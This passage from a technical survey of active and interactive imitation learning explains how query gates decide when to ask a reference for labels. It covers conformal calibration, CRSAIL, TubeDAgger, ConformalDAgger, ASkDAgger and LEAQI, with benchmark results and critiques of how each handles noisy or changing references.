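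3. Choose α, the share of new cases that may exceed the threshold.
4. Set the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 19 calibration scores and α = 0.2, the threshold is the 16th smallest score, because 20 × 0.8 = 16. A new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 16 in 20 chance (80%) of not exceeding the threshold.

*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this argument works for any distribution because it uses only the ranks of the scores. The argument also requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) states the guarantee under this condition. Cards from a shuffled pack are exchangeable, but successive frames of a drive are not,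 because a car near the kerb in one frame is probably near it in the next.

The guarantee concerns how often scores exceed the threshold, and it holds even if the score is uninformative. A gate that scored states at random would still query the intended 20% of them, but its choices would be no better than chance.

A common score is the residual, the distance between a prediction and the observed outcome, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses as its example. In imitation learning, the observed outcome is the reference's action, so calibrating the residual gives an interval around the learner's action that should contain the reference's action 80% of the time. If the reference is wrong, the interval contains the wrong action just as often.

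### CRSAIL: distance to recorded states

Firouzkouhi and colleagues call their method CRSAIL, short for Conformalized Rejection Sampling for Active Imitation Learning. They argue that disagreement within an ensemble is a poor measure of novelty, because the copies can also disagree in familiar states where several actions are acceptable. CRSAIL ignores actions and measures the distance from a state x to the K-th nearest recorded state:

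s_K(x) = the radius of the smallest ball around x that contains K recorded states

With K = 3 and recorded states at positions 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 4.0 on a line, a new state at 1.2 has three recorded states within 0.2, so its score is 0.2. A new state at 3.9 is only 0.1 from its nearest neighbour, but its third nearest is 2.8 away, so its score is 2.8, because one recorded state nearby is not enough for a region to count as familiar.

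To calibrate the gate, the developer lets the first learner, trained by cloning, run for several episodes. The score of each visited state is its distance to the initial demonstrations, so calibration needs no new labels. The threshold, a radius R, is the conformal quantile of these scores. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The learner completes an episode on its own.
2. The gate computes s_K for every visited state, using all the data recorded so far.
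3. The reference labels the states where s_K exceeds R.
4. These states join the dataset and the learner trains again.

Querying after the episode avoids handovers, and the labels cover the learner's own states, as in DAgger. But nobody steps in to prevent a crash during the episode, and people often label stored states badly.

### Why a rate of 93% produces few queries

In the benchmark, Firouzkouhi and colleagues used α = 0.93 on two tasks and 0.95 on the third. With 1,000 calibration states and α = 0.93, R is the 71st smallest distance, so about 93% of the states the first learner visits count as novel. Yet on one task CRSAIL made 3.4% as many queries as DAgger.

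The difference arises because R stays fixed while the scores fall. Each new label brings the nearest recorded states closer to the states the learner visits next. The learner also improves and spends more time where the data is already dense. When balancing a pendulum, for example, a competent learner stays near upright and passes through almost the same states repeatedly. Once enough of these states are recorded, queries nearly stop.

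α therefore works as a dial and not as a query rate. On Pusher, a task in which a robot arm pushes a cylinder to a target, α = 0.5 led to queries in 6% to 11% of steps, depending on the size of the initial dataset. α = 0.93 led to queries in 20% to 38% of steps, and α = 0.99 in 54% to 67%. At 0.5, only 16 of 25 runs reached the reference's level of performance. From 0.91 upwards all of them did. Changing K between 1 and 9 made little difference.

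Firouzkouhi and colleagues describe the conformal guarantee as an idealised reference because the states are not exchangeable. The policy changes after every update, and neighbouring states in an episode resemble each other. Even if the guarantee held, it would be weak. With α = 0.93, it would ensure only that at least 7% of new states lie within R of the data, not that the learner acts well there.

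Firouzkouhi and colleagues advise against the obvious remedy of recalibrating after each update, because about 93% of current states would again count as novel under a new quantile, however familiar they had become. They report that periodic recalibration largely removed the decline in queries. ThriftyDAgger's moving quantiles have the same drawback.

Recalibration can also be unreliable. Li and colleagues left three rival gates that need new runs after every policy update out of the real-robot tests of Reward-DAgger, because calibration on 20 runs was highly unstable. Such instability is expected, because the conformal guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. With 20 independent scores and α = 0.1, about one threshold in twenty will be so low that more than 21% of new cases exceed it.

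One weakness of a fixed radius is that it depends on the first learner. If that learner already stays close to the demonstrations, R will be tiny and the gate will query many familiar states. If the learner strays far from them, R will be large and the gate may treat sparsely covered regions as familiar.

### The CRSAIL benchmark

Firouzkouhi and colleagues compared four methods on three simulated tasks: balancing a double pendulum, Pusher, and keeping Hopper, a one-legged robot, moving without a fall. The reference for each task was a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They ran each method 25 times per task, using five initial datasets at each of five sizes. Within a task, all methods trained for the same number of steps. They counted a run as reaching the reference's level when the learner's average reward over 100 test episodes was at least 95% of the reference's.

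| Task | Method | Total queries, as a share of DAgger's | Queries until the reference's level | Runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | DAgger | 100% | 2,322 | 25 |
| | EnsembleDAgger | 10.0% | 796 | 22 |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 9.8% | 364 | 22 |
| | CRSAIL | 3.4% | 252 | 25 |
| Pusher | DAgger | 100% | 488 | 25 |
| | EnsembleDAgger | 54.2% | 298 | 25 |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 64.5% | 884 | 17 |
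| | CRSAIL | 28.3% | 219 | 25 |
| Hopper | DAgger | 100% | 3,714 | 25 |
| | EnsembleDAgger | 86.2% | 2,129 | 25 |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 27.6% | 1,505 | 22 |
| | CRSAIL | 36.7% | 2,338 | 24 |

The fourth column averages the five dataset sizes and leaves out runs that never reached the reference's level, which favours methods that often failed.

CRSAIL was clearly the most label-efficient method on the first two tasks. The totals exaggerate its advantage over DAgger, though, because DAgger keeps collecting labels long after its learner has succeeded. On Pusher, DAgger's learner needed about 488 labels to reach the reference's level, and DAgger then collected another 1,500. Up to that point, CRSAIL used 45% as many labels as DAgger, compared with 28% in total. Measured up to the same point, the figure is 11% on the pendulum and 63% on Hopper. The automatic decline in CRSAIL's labelling is still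 useful to a developer who has no reward signal and so can't tell when to stop.

On Hopper, ThriftyDAgger made fewer queries than CRSAIL by either count, but three of its runs failed to reach the reference's level, compared with only one of CRSAIL's. EnsembleDAgger also reached that level with slightly fewer labels than CRSAIL, but then kept querying.

ThriftyDAgger did worse on Pusher with more initial data. All its runs succeeded with 1,000 or 2,000 initial labels, but only 80% did with 5,000, 40% with 10,000 and 20% with 20,000. It made about 1,300 queries at every size. One possible reason for the decline is that ThriftyDAgger hands control to the reference, so its new labels often come from the reference's usual path, which a large initial dataset already covers. CRSAIL's learner acts alone and gets labels for its own mistakes.

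The tuning may also have contributed. Firouzkouhi and colleagues kept the published settings for tasks that a baseline's original paper had covered. For the others, they raised the query rate from near zero and chose the lowest setting that succeeded in most runs on one fixed initial dataset. This is a sensible way to find a baseline that makes few queries, but it leaves little margin for changes in the initial data. For CRSAIL, they chose a slightly conservative α. They acknowledge that a higher target rate might have helped ThriftyDAgger on Pusher, though it would have required more queries.

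The benchmark leaves out SafeDAgger, on the grounds that later methods subsume its gate. It also leaves out LazyDAgger, which often stopped querying in pilot runs and then failed to improve. The benchmark therefore does not directly test whether a novelty gate beats a classifier that predicts disagreement. Its version of EnsembleDAgger also cannot be the original rule, because that rule needs the reference policy's action at every step.

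### When the recorded data is bad

Two of the reference policies in this benchmark were imperfect. The pendulum policy succeeded in 90% of its runs, and the Hopper policy usually hopped a few times before it fell. Firouzkouhi and colleagues consider Hopper close to a worst case for CRSAIL, because the data mixes states from good and bad behaviour, which makes novelty less informative.

CRSAIL measures only whether labels exist nearby, which is a problem when those labels are bad. Suppose the Hopper reference leans too far forward before it falls, and five such states are on record with the actions that failed to save it. With K = 5, a learner that leans the same way is close enough to the recorded states that the gate requests no label. Replacing the reference with a better one would not help, because the gate would never query the new reference in that region. A developer would first have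 to find and delete the bad labels, which would make the region novel again. Shafir and colleagues' filter for suspicious labels has a similar effect.

Random slips are less of a danger, because K acts as a minimum number of labels per neighbourhood. If the reference randomly picks the wrong one of two actions 5% of the time, the majority of five independent labels is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. But the five labels may come from consecutive moments of one episode, where a late or mistaken reaction can affect them all.

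The pendulum results are mildly reassuring, because neither CRSAIL's learners nor DAgger's seem to have copied many of the reference's failures. If a failed run earns almost nothing, a learner that never fails would score about 111% of this reference's average. CRSAIL's learners peaked at 107.6% on average and DAgger's at 108.9%. Selection can't explain why both did so well, because DAgger recorded every label. Firouzkouhi and colleagues did not count wrong labels or vary the reference's quality.

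TubeDAgger, the method of Lemmel and colleagues, goes further by fixing the whole familiar region before training starts. It uses the reference's runs to compute a reach-tube, a sequence of ellipsoids that should contain the states the reference reaches at each moment, at a chosen confidence level (80% in the experiments). The learner acts while it is well inside the tube. The reference takes over near the edge and gives control back when the state is closer to the centre. On HalfCheetah, TubeDAgger needed an average of 84 changes of control before the learner solved the task, compared with 536 for LazyDAgger, although its final reward was lower (9,135 against 10,197). The thresholds transferred well between tasks, but the median reward on the simplest pendulum fell from 1,000 to 511 when the reference took over only at the very edge and gave control back at 90% of the radius. The method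 also requires matching the current state to a moment in the reference's run. It reduces to cloning if the tube is too narrow, and learning ends early if the tube is too wide. Because the tube encloses wherever the reference goes, the reference's habitual mistakes, such as brushing the kerb, become part of the safe region.

### ConformalDAgger: a reference that changes

CRSAIL relies on recorded labels staying valid. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2025) study reference policies that change. For example, someone who taught a robot to wipe a whiteboard in straight lines may later decide that zigzags clean better. An ensemble trained on the old data can still agree fully on straight lines, so measuring its disagreement would not reveal the change.

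Their method, ConformalDAgger, puts an interval around the learner's action and adjusts its width q whenever the reference provides an action:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + (γ/pₜ)(errₜ − α)

Here errₜ is 1 if the reference's action falls outside the interval and 0 if it falls inside. α is the intended share of misses, γ sets the step size, and pₜ is the probability of receiving an action from the reference at that step. Without feedback, q stays the same. The full method tracks an upper and a lower width for each component of the action.

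Suppose α is 0.1 and γ/pₜ is 0.02. A miss widens the interval by 0.018 and a hit narrows it by 0.002, so nine hits cancel one miss. If more than one in ten outcomes is a miss, the interval grows. Dividing by pₜ compensates for rare feedback. When the reference responds at one step in five, each response counts five times as much.

The learner requests help when the interval's overall size exceeds a threshold τ. The reference can also intervene unprompted, and the learner first detects a change through these occasional interventions. A few unexpected actions from the reference widen the interval past τ, and the learner starts to query.

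This update does not need exchangeable data. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for any data, the share of misses approaches α over a long enough sequence. They acknowledge that the bound is loose for short episodes. With a constant γ of 0.004, a pₜ of 0.2 and errors of at most 0.1, the bound guarantees only that the share of misses after 100 steps is within 0.3 of the 0.1 target. The method also resets the interval at the start of each episode.

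They first tested the update on share prices. On Amazon's price history, with the true price visible 10% of the time and a coverage target of 90%, one simple forecasting model reached coverage of 87.6% to 93.7%, depending on the step size. Without the division by pₜ, coverage was 69.0% to 90.3%. The division raised coverage by widening the intervals, which were about nine times as wide at the largest step size.

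In the main simulation, a robot carried a cup to a goal. Training lasted 15 episodes of two runs each, with a 20% chance at every step that the reference would intervene unprompted. At the fifth episode, the reference switched to a different goal. Under ConformalDAgger, the reference's share of steps rose at once from about 20% to about 60%, while under EnsembleDAgger it stayed near 30%. At the switch, ConformalDAgger's intervals missed the reference's action at most 40% of the time, compared with 100% for EnsembleDAgger's. ConformalDAgger's learner then matched the new behaviour sooner. LazyDAgger also detected the change, but used more interventions.

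ConformalDAgger again adapted faster than EnsembleDAgger on average when the goal moved in several small steps. It had no clear advantage when the reference stayed the same or when the robot started from a new position. It also had none when the reference gave unprompted feedback at 90% of steps, because every method then received plenty of new labels.

The whiteboard test used a real robot arm, 50 straight-line demonstrations and 25 further runs with a person who had switched to zigzags. After the switch, ConformalDAgger requested more help, while SafeDAgger and EnsembleDAgger increased their requests only slightly. The robot using ConformalDAgger also drew a clearer zigzag after retraining. Zhao and colleagues judged the paths by eye and tested only one change of strategy, so the result shows that the method can work on a physical robot but not how reliably it does so.

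Calibration still requires a choice of τ. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), the preprint of the same work, tests how sensitive the results are to that choice. At τ = 0.03 the learner requested help at 70% to 80% of steps in the first episode, before anything had changed. At 0.18 or above it could fail to react to the change and had to rely on unprompted interventions. Results were fairly stable between 0.03 and 0.15, whereas EnsembleDAgger already missed the change at 0.09. The preprint also reports that, with noisy references, the intervals became too narrow and the share of misses rose above the target when unprompted feedback was frequent.

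The greater concern for data quality is that ConformalDAgger can't distinguish an operator who has changed strategy from one who is performing worse. Suppose a tired operator starts to put the cup down short of its goal. The actions no longer fit the interval, so it widens, and the learner requests more labels just as those labels get worse. In the cup simulation, the dataset held only the latest 300 labels. At a 60% intervention rate, an episode of two full 100-step runs adds 120 labels, so three episodes would replace every good label. Discarding old data helps the learner follow a real change of strategy, but it also removes the evidence that the reference used to do better. Zhao and colleagues tested only deliberate changes, and their simulated reference always acted correctly for its current goal.

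### ASkDAgger: calibrating on the learner's failures

ASkDAgger calibrates its gate on whether the learner's plan would have worked, which is usually what a supervisor cares about most. It applies to decisions that a person has time to inspect, such as where a robot should pick up an object and put it down. When the learner is uncertain, it displays its plan, and the reference confirms or rejects it. Each answer shows whether a plan with that level of uncertainty was valid.

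The developer chooses one of three targets. Sensitivity is the share of invalid plans that lead to a query. Specificity is the share of valid plans that the learner carries out without a query. The system's success rate is the share of tasks that the learner and the reference complete between them. Suppose 20 of 100 plans are invalid, and the gate triggers a query for 18 of those and for 24 of the 80 valid ones. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 70%. Two invalid plans go ahead, so the success rate is 98% if the reference is always right.

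The difficulty is that the gate never finds out whether an unqueried plan was valid. A threshold based only on queried plans would ignore failures at low uncertainty. *ASkDAgger* handles this in four steps:

1. Take a window of recent plans and correct their uncertainty scores for the way training has since changed them.
2. Use the confirmed and rejected plans to fit a logistic curve, which gives the probability of failure at each level of uncertainty.
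3. Fill in the missing outcomes by random draws from that curve, and find the threshold that meets the target.
4. Repeat the draws several times and use the median threshold.

The gate also makes some queries at random, to gather evidence about plans in which the learner is confident. These queries count towards the sensitivity target. If the gate queries 20% of steps at random and the target is 90%, the threshold has to catch only 87.5% of failures, because random queries will catch a fifth of the remaining 12.5%. For the same reason, sensitivity can't go below 20%.

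In a test on handwritten digits, the average sensitivity over ten repetitions was within 0.01 of the target for every target from 0.1 to 0.9. Without the filled-in outcomes, a target of 0.9 produced a sensitivity of only 0.63. The test is good evidence that the calibration works when the answers are correct, as they were here.

ASkDAgger also changes what enters the training data. When the reference confirms a plan, the robot carries it out and the learner's own action becomes a demonstration. When the reference rejects a plan, it demonstrates the right action and can also relabel the plan with a goal it would have achieved. If the command was to insert the red bolt and the robot planned to pick up the green one, the plan becomes a valid demonstration for the green bolt.

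In simulated sorting and packing tasks, learners trained with ASkDAgger did as well as or better than those trained with versions of SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, and needed far fewer new demonstrations from the reference. The advantage was clearest for objects that no training command had mentioned. Some of these objects were not entirely new to the learner, because they had appeared as distractors during training, and relabelled mistakes could supply examples of them. On a physical engine assembly task, the gate's sensitivity also stayed close to its target over 150 demonstrations.

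How much effort this saves depends on how much effort each answer takes. In a 45-minute recording of the assembly task, a confirmation took 3.7 seconds on average, a relabelling 7.5 and a new demonstration 7.0. With robot movement and resets included, a confirmation took about 37 seconds and a demonstration about 40, so confirming saved little time. Relabelling needed no extra robot movement and stayed at about 8 seconds. *ASkDAgger* reports that if all three kinds of answer are counted as equal effort, the method requires the most effort of those tested on familiar objects.

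*ASkDAgger* assumes high-quality answers and leaves imperfect teachers to future work. In the simulations, a program checked each plan by carrying it out and then resetting the scene. If a person approved plans too readily, the learner's mistakes would enter the data as demonstrations. The gate would also count them as successes, which would lower the estimated risk at those levels of uncertainty and lead to fewer queries. People may well judge a displayed plan more accurately than they can demonstrate an action, but the experiments did not measure this.

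Among recent demonstrations, ASkDAgger most often replays those in which the learner was confident and the reference rejected its plan. These are valuable corrections when the reference is right, but if it rejected a correct plan, the learner trains on the wrong label more often than on most others. A filter on observed disagreement would favour that label in much the same way. ASkDAgger reduces the weight of each replay to compensate, so the damage may be small.

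The target success rate also depends on the reference being right, because the calculation counts every queried plan as a success. Suppose the target is 95% and the gate queries 40% of plans. If the reference answers one query in ten wrongly, another 4% of tasks fail and the real success rate is 91%.

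## LEAQI: a cheap, error-prone reference checked by a costly expert

ASkDAgger and the gates before it query a single reference and have nothing to check its answers against. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020) uses two references, a heuristic and an expert. The heuristic, which might be a dictionary or a set of rules, gives free but unreliable labels, while the expert's labels are accurate but expensive. The paper's method, LEAQI (Learning to Query for Imitation), trains a classifier to predict where the two would disagree and queries the expert mostly in those states.

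When a learner and its reference disagree, either could be wrong. LEAQI assumes that the expert is right, so it treats every disagreement between the expert and the heuristic as the heuristic's error. Unlike SafeDAgger and its successors, LEAQI therefore filters for a reference's mistakes.

### One word and two gates

Brantley and colleagues study tasks in which the learner labels a text one word at a time, from left to right. In named entity recognition, the labels are person, organisation, location, miscellaneous name, and O for a word outside any name. The state is the sentence together with the learner's labels so far, and the action is the next label. The learner labels the whole sentence by itself, as in DAgger without mixing. Two gates then determine, for each word, whether to record a label and whose.

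The example in the LEAQI paper begins "After completing his Ph.D., Ellis worked at Bell Labs". The heuristic, which looks words up in a list of known names, correctly labels "Bell" and "Labs" as an organisation but wrongly labels "Ellis" as O, the tag for words that aren't part of a name.

The first gate measures the learner's certainty z, the gap between the scores of its two favourite labels. It collects a label with probability b/(b + z), where b is a constant that the developer chooses. The rule comes from Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni (2006), in *Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear Classification*. In their slides, Brantley and colleagues use probabilities as scores, so z lies between 0 and 1:

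| Learner's top two probabilities | z | Chance of collecting a label, b = 0.5 | Chance with b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 and 0.45 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.55 and 0.35 | 0.2 | 71% | 20% |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% | 9% |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 33% | 5% |

The chance approaches 1 as z approaches 0. One sentence in the paper mistakenly gives a probability near zero for a very uncertain model, but the formula is clear.

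With probabilities as scores and b = 0.5, the value Brantley and colleagues settled on, even a completely certain learner collects a label a third of the time. So their statement that a very certain learner never triggers an expert query isn't quite true. Of the three values they tried (0.5, 1 and 1.5), 0.5 was the strictest.

Suppose the learner gives "Labs" a z of 0.2 and the first gate selects this state for labelling. The second gate, the difference classifier, then predicts whether the expert would disagree with the heuristic in this state. Here it predicts agreement, so LEAQI records the heuristic's label, organisation, without querying the expert. The label is correct, since the expert would have given the same one.

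When the classifier predicts disagreement, LEAQI queries the expert and records the expert's label. It also stores whether the two references disagreed, as a training example for the classifier. The first classifier predicts disagreement everywhere, so the expert supplies all the early labels.

### Errors that the classifier never sees

The heuristic labels "Ellis" as O, but the expert would label it as person. If the classifier wrongly predicts that the two agree, LEAQI records O without querying the expert, and the error goes undetected. In Brantley and colleagues' example, the learner had labelled "Ellis" correctly, so training on O would make it less likely to choose the right label.

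This is the problem of one-sided feedback. The classifier finds out whether it was right only when it predicts disagreement, because only that prediction leads to a query. Its two possible errors also have very different costs. Suppose the certainty gate lets through 1,000 words, and the heuristic is wrong on 200 of them:

| Classifier's prediction | Heuristic right | Heuristic wrong |
|---|---|---|
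| Agreement, so LEAQI records the heuristic's label | 700 | 50 |
| Disagreement, so LEAQI queries the expert | 100 | 150 |

The 100 false predictions of disagreement waste 100 queries but add no wrong labels to the data, because the expert's labels are correct. The 50 false predictions of agreement add 50 wrong labels. In total, 250 queries reduce the share of wrong labels from 20% to 5%.

But the classifier's next training set contains only the 250 words the expert labelled, and none of the 50 missed errors. If those errors have a common cause, such as surnames that aren't on the list, the next classifier will probably miss them again. Meanwhile the learner trains on the wrong labels and may become more certain that surnames get an O. The certainty gate will then collect labels for surnames less often, which makes a correction even less likely.

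### Apple tasting

LEAQI's remedy is to query the expert in some of the cases where the classifier predicts agreement. The idea comes from *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, in which Helmbold, Littlestone and Long defined a model for learners that get feedback only on the cases they accept. A person sorting apples can find out whether one is good only by tasting it, which corresponds to querying the expert in LEAQI, and never learns about the ones thrown away.

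According to the paper's prose, LEAQI checks a predicted agreement with probability

√((m + 1)/t)

where t is the number of earlier queries and m is the number of times the classifier turned out to be wrong in them. After 100 queries with three mistakes, the rate is 20%. With no mistakes it would be 10%, and after 10,000 queries with no mistakes it would be 1%. A classifier that keeps making mistakes in 4% of cases keeps a check rate of about 20%, however long training lasts.

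At a rate of 20%, the expert would check 150 of the 750 predicted agreements in the table above and find about ten of the 50 wrong labels. The other 40 would still enter the data. The direct benefit is small, but the checks would also give the classifier ten examples of a kind of error otherwise missing from its training data, so it could learn to predict similar ones.

Most words are not names, so a single overall count of mistakes could hide a serious problem. Suppose 150 of 1,000 words are names, and the heuristic finds 27% of them, as it did in the experiment, and labels the other 110 or so O. A classifier that always predicted agreement would be right nearly nine times in ten, but it would let all 110 errors into the data. Brantley and colleagues therefore keep separate counts for each label the heuristic gives. They also raise the check rate for common labels. If a label accounts for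 a share w of the earlier queries, its rate becomes the original rate to the power 1 − w. A 20% rate rises to 85% for a label with a 90% share.

Making the checks random has some theoretical support. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* considers T rounds in which the best available rule makes k mistakes. For the sets of rules the paper classifies as hard, mistakes grow roughly as k + √T for a learner that can randomise and as √(kT) for one that can't. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, k = 100 and T = 10,000 give 200 and 1,000 mistakes. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) extends the model to learners that also choose which case to judge next, whereas LEAQI takes the words in order.

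### The printed rule is reversed

The paper's pseudocode doesn't match its prose. The apple-tasting routine draws a random number r and returns "true" if the classifier's output is 1 and r ≤ √((m + 1)/t). The main algorithm records the heuristic's label when the routine returns "true" and queries the expert otherwise. If an output of 1 means agreement, the learner following the pseudocode accepts the heuristic's label in exactly the cases where, according to the prose, it should check that label with the expert.

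The difference is large. These are the shares of predicted agreements that the expert would check after 100 queries about one label:

| Classifier's mistakes in 100 queries | Prose | Pseudocode | Prose, label with a 90% share | Pseudocode, label with a 90% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 80% | 85% | 15% |
| 24 | 50% | 50% | 93% | 7% |

Under the printed rule, the expert checks the classifier less often as it makes more mistakes, which defeats the purpose.

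The pseudocode also uses 1 inconsistently. It means disagreement when the algorithm sets up the first classifier and agreement when the algorithm stores the expert's verdict. If 1 means disagreement in the routine, the expert labels every state where the classifier predicts agreement, and LEAQI records the heuristic's label in some states where the classifier predicts disagreement. The poster by Brantley and colleagues describes something close to this, in which the routine changes some predictions of disagreement to agreement.

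Brantley and colleagues almost certainly intended the version in the prose. Both the classifier's mistakes and the adjustment for common labels increase expert queries only in that version. Anyone reimplementing LEAQI should query the expert when the classifier predicts agreement and r ≤ √((m + 1)/t), and should compare the result with the released code.

### Three language tasks

Brantley and colleagues tested LEAQI on three tasks with very different heuristics. Precision is the share of the names or phrases the heuristic marks that are correct, and recall is the share of the real names or phrases that it finds. The F-score combines the two and is high only when both are high.

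| Task | Sentences | Possible labels | Heuristic | Heuristic's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in English news | 14,987 | 5 | List of names from Wikipedia | Precision 88%, recall 27%, F-score 41% |
| Keyphrases in English scientific papers | 2,809 | 2 | Program that ranks words without any labelled training data | Precision 20%, recall 44%, F-score 27% |
| Parts of speech in modern Greek | 1,662 | 17 | Small dictionary from Wiktionary | Covers 10% of words, 67% accurate on those |

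The heuristic labels Greek words outside the dictionary "other", so it gets the right part of speech for only about 7% of words, not counting any that really belong under "other".

The learner and the difference classifier both used fixed word representations from BERT, a pretrained language model, with only a final layer trained on top. Each method made one pass through the data and was tested after every 1,000 words. The results are averages of three runs.

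The main baselines were DAgger, which queries the expert for every word, and Active DAgger, which has LEAQI's certainty gate but no heuristic. Active methods beat DAgger on all three tasks for the same number of queries. The advantage was largest for keyphrases and small for names. LEAQI made the fewest queries.

Brantley and colleagues report these results as curves, without a table of queries saved or final scores. Judging by the scales of the plots, the best F-scores were roughly 0.7 for names and 0.4 for keyphrases, and the best accuracy on Greek was roughly 0.9. LEAQI also appears to have queried the expert for fewer than 20,000 of about 50,000 words in the keyphrase task, and for fewer than 16,000 of about 25,000 in the Greek one.

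These savings are measured in words, and a person's time may not fall by as much. Brantley and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling also included a fixed amount of effort for reading. An annotator who labels one word in each of 20 sentences still has to read all 20.

LEAQI learned quickly on names but never quite reached Active DAgger's final score. Brantley and colleagues think the difference classifier probably became too confident too soon, especially on words that the heuristic labelled O. That is hard to reconcile with apple tasting as the paper describes it, which would have checked most of those words if O dominated the queries. The code may have differed from the description, or the classifier's training may have failed for another reason.

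They also tried a simpler use of the heuristic, giving its label to the learner as an extra input. This sometimes helped a little, but it was less effective than LEAQI on keyphrases and Greek and didn't help on names. With this method, the learner has to learn when the heuristic is reliable, and every training example still needs an expert label.

### Without the checks, and with a useless heuristic

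The most informative experiment removed apple tasting. Without it, the learner improved faster at first on names and keyphrases but levelled off at a much lower score. Removing it made little difference on Greek. One likely reason is that the dictionary is so rarely right that a good classifier seldom predicts agreement, which leaves few predictions to check.

This is good evidence that the heuristic's unseen errors harm the learner, since the versions differed only in their checks. Brantley and colleagues attribute the low plateau to heavily biased training data, which fits the mechanism. But they didn't count the wrong labels each version recorded, so we can't tell from the experiment how many errors the checks kept out.

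They also tested LEAQI with a heuristic that gave random labels. It did no worse than Active DAgger on any of the tasks, because the classifier quickly learned to rely on the expert. This is reassuring, but a useless heuristic is fairly easy to detect. With five labels, a random one is wrong 80% of the time, so predicting disagreement everywhere is a sensible policy. A heuristic that makes random errors on one word in ten would be harder to handle. If nothing about the state distinguishes the errors, the classifier can't pick them out, and LEAQI has to accept them or query the expert about nearly everything.

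Brantley and colleagues point out another limit. In a task with only two labels, anyone who knows the heuristic's label and whether it is wrong also knows the right answer, so the difference classifier may be as hard to learn as the task itself. However, LEAQI still saved queries on the keyphrase task, which has two labels.

### Weak and strong labellers

The difference classifier comes from Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015), in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*. Their example is medical image classification, where a physician gives expensive, accurate labels and a medical resident gives cheaper labels that are sometimes wrong. Zhang and Chaudhuri observed that it is statistically inconsistent to train an ordinary classifier to predict where the two differ and use the resident's label everywhere else. When the classifier wrongly predicts agreement, it biases the labels, so the final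 model may never approach the best one available, even with unlimited data.

They solve this by setting a hard limit on false predictions of agreement. Among the classifiers within the limit, they choose the one that sends the fewest examples to the expert. In the earlier example of 1,000 words, the classifier made 150 errors, 50 of which were false predictions of agreement. Suppose another classifier sends 500 words to the expert and misses five of the heuristic's errors. Because 305 of its queries are unnecessary, it makes 310 errors in all. Ordinary training would select the first classifier, but a limit of ten false predictions of agreement would exclude it. The second needs 250 more queries and reduces the share of wrong labels from 5% to 0.5%.

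Zhang and Chaudhuri also avoid one-sided feedback by training a new difference classifier in every round on a random sample that both labellers have labelled. To keep the sample small, they draw it only from the region where the plausible models still disagree, since the algorithm requests labels nowhere else. LEAQI borrows this restriction by training its classifier only on states that pass the certainty gate, but it relies on apple tasting instead of a separate random sample.

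The random sample makes a proof possible, but even for a very simple set of difference classifiers, the formula can require more than a million examples with both labels in one round. Its constants are there for the proof and aren't meant as a guide to how many examples are needed in practice.

LEAQI comes with a proof that, with high probability, the final model's error will be within a chosen margin of the best possible. The proof requires the set of difference classifiers to include one that rarely predicts agreement wrongly. This is easy to meet, because a classifier that always predicts disagreement never makes that error. To save labels, the classifier must also predict agreement on a good share of the contested examples. In the worst case, the number of labels needed from the physician is of the same order as without the resident. If the resident is wrong mainly on borderline images,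 the method saves labels at first but not later, when most of the remaining requests concern those images.

Zhang and Chaudhuri add that their algorithm is meant for a biased weak labeller and works less well when the errors are random. A difference classifier can learn where systematic errors occur but can't predict random ones, so its strengths are the opposite of those of repeated labelling.

### What LEAQI takes for granted

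LEAQI has no comparable proof. Its analysis restates DAgger's guarantee, which limits how much worse than the expert the learner can be. Brantley and colleagues define the error of the best possible difference classifier, but that error doesn't appear in either of their theorems. They assume that the certainty gate and the classifier both work well, and note that a stronger result would be difficult to prove.

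The gap matters because the guarantee measures the learner's loss against the expert's labels, while LEAQI trains on a mixture of labels from the expert and the heuristic. If LEAQI keeps wrongly predicting that the two agree, the learner can fit its training data perfectly and still differ from the expert on every surname that the heuristic misses.

The expert in the experiments was also simulated. It had access to the correct answers and always gave the best label for the score in use, so the experiments did not test LEAQI with an expert who makes mistakes. LEAQI cannot detect such mistakes. If the expert is wrong and the heuristic is right, LEAQI counts a disagreement, records the expert's wrong label, and trains the classifier to query the expert about similar words.

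Errors that both references make are harder to find. Suppose the list of names contains "Jordan" only as a country, and a hurried annotator also labels it as a location in a sentence about a basketball player. The labels match, so the classifier learns that the heuristic is reliable on such words, and LEAQI will query the expert about them less often.

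## Theory: how many queries a noisy reference requires

LEAQI, SafeDAgger and SafeDAgger's direct successors have no proven limit on the number of expert queries, but several other methods do. The oldest proofs assume a reference that never makes mistakes, while later ones allow for random errors. None of these proofs protects against systematic errors, because they all compare the learner with the reference's own usual behaviour.

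### RAIL: querying states that the task can reach

An ordinary active learner chooses its queries from a large pool of unlabelled examples, which should resemble those it will meet later. For imitation, the pool should contain the states that the reference visits. The learner can't collect these states without querying the reference, because the reference has to choose an action at every step of a run. *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (Judah, Fern and Dietterich, 2012) uses the example of a bicycle to explain why a pool of arbitrary states is a poor substitute. In many possible states, the bicycle is already falling and no action can save it. A learner may be very uncertain about those states and query them often, but the answers can't improve its riding.

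Their method, RAIL (Reduction-based Active Imitation Learning), takes its pool of states from the learner's own runs in a simulator, which need no labels. It trains a new policy in each of T rounds, where T is the number of steps in a run. In each round, a standard active learning algorithm queries the reference about states that the previous round's policy visits, until the new policy's error rate on such states is at most e.

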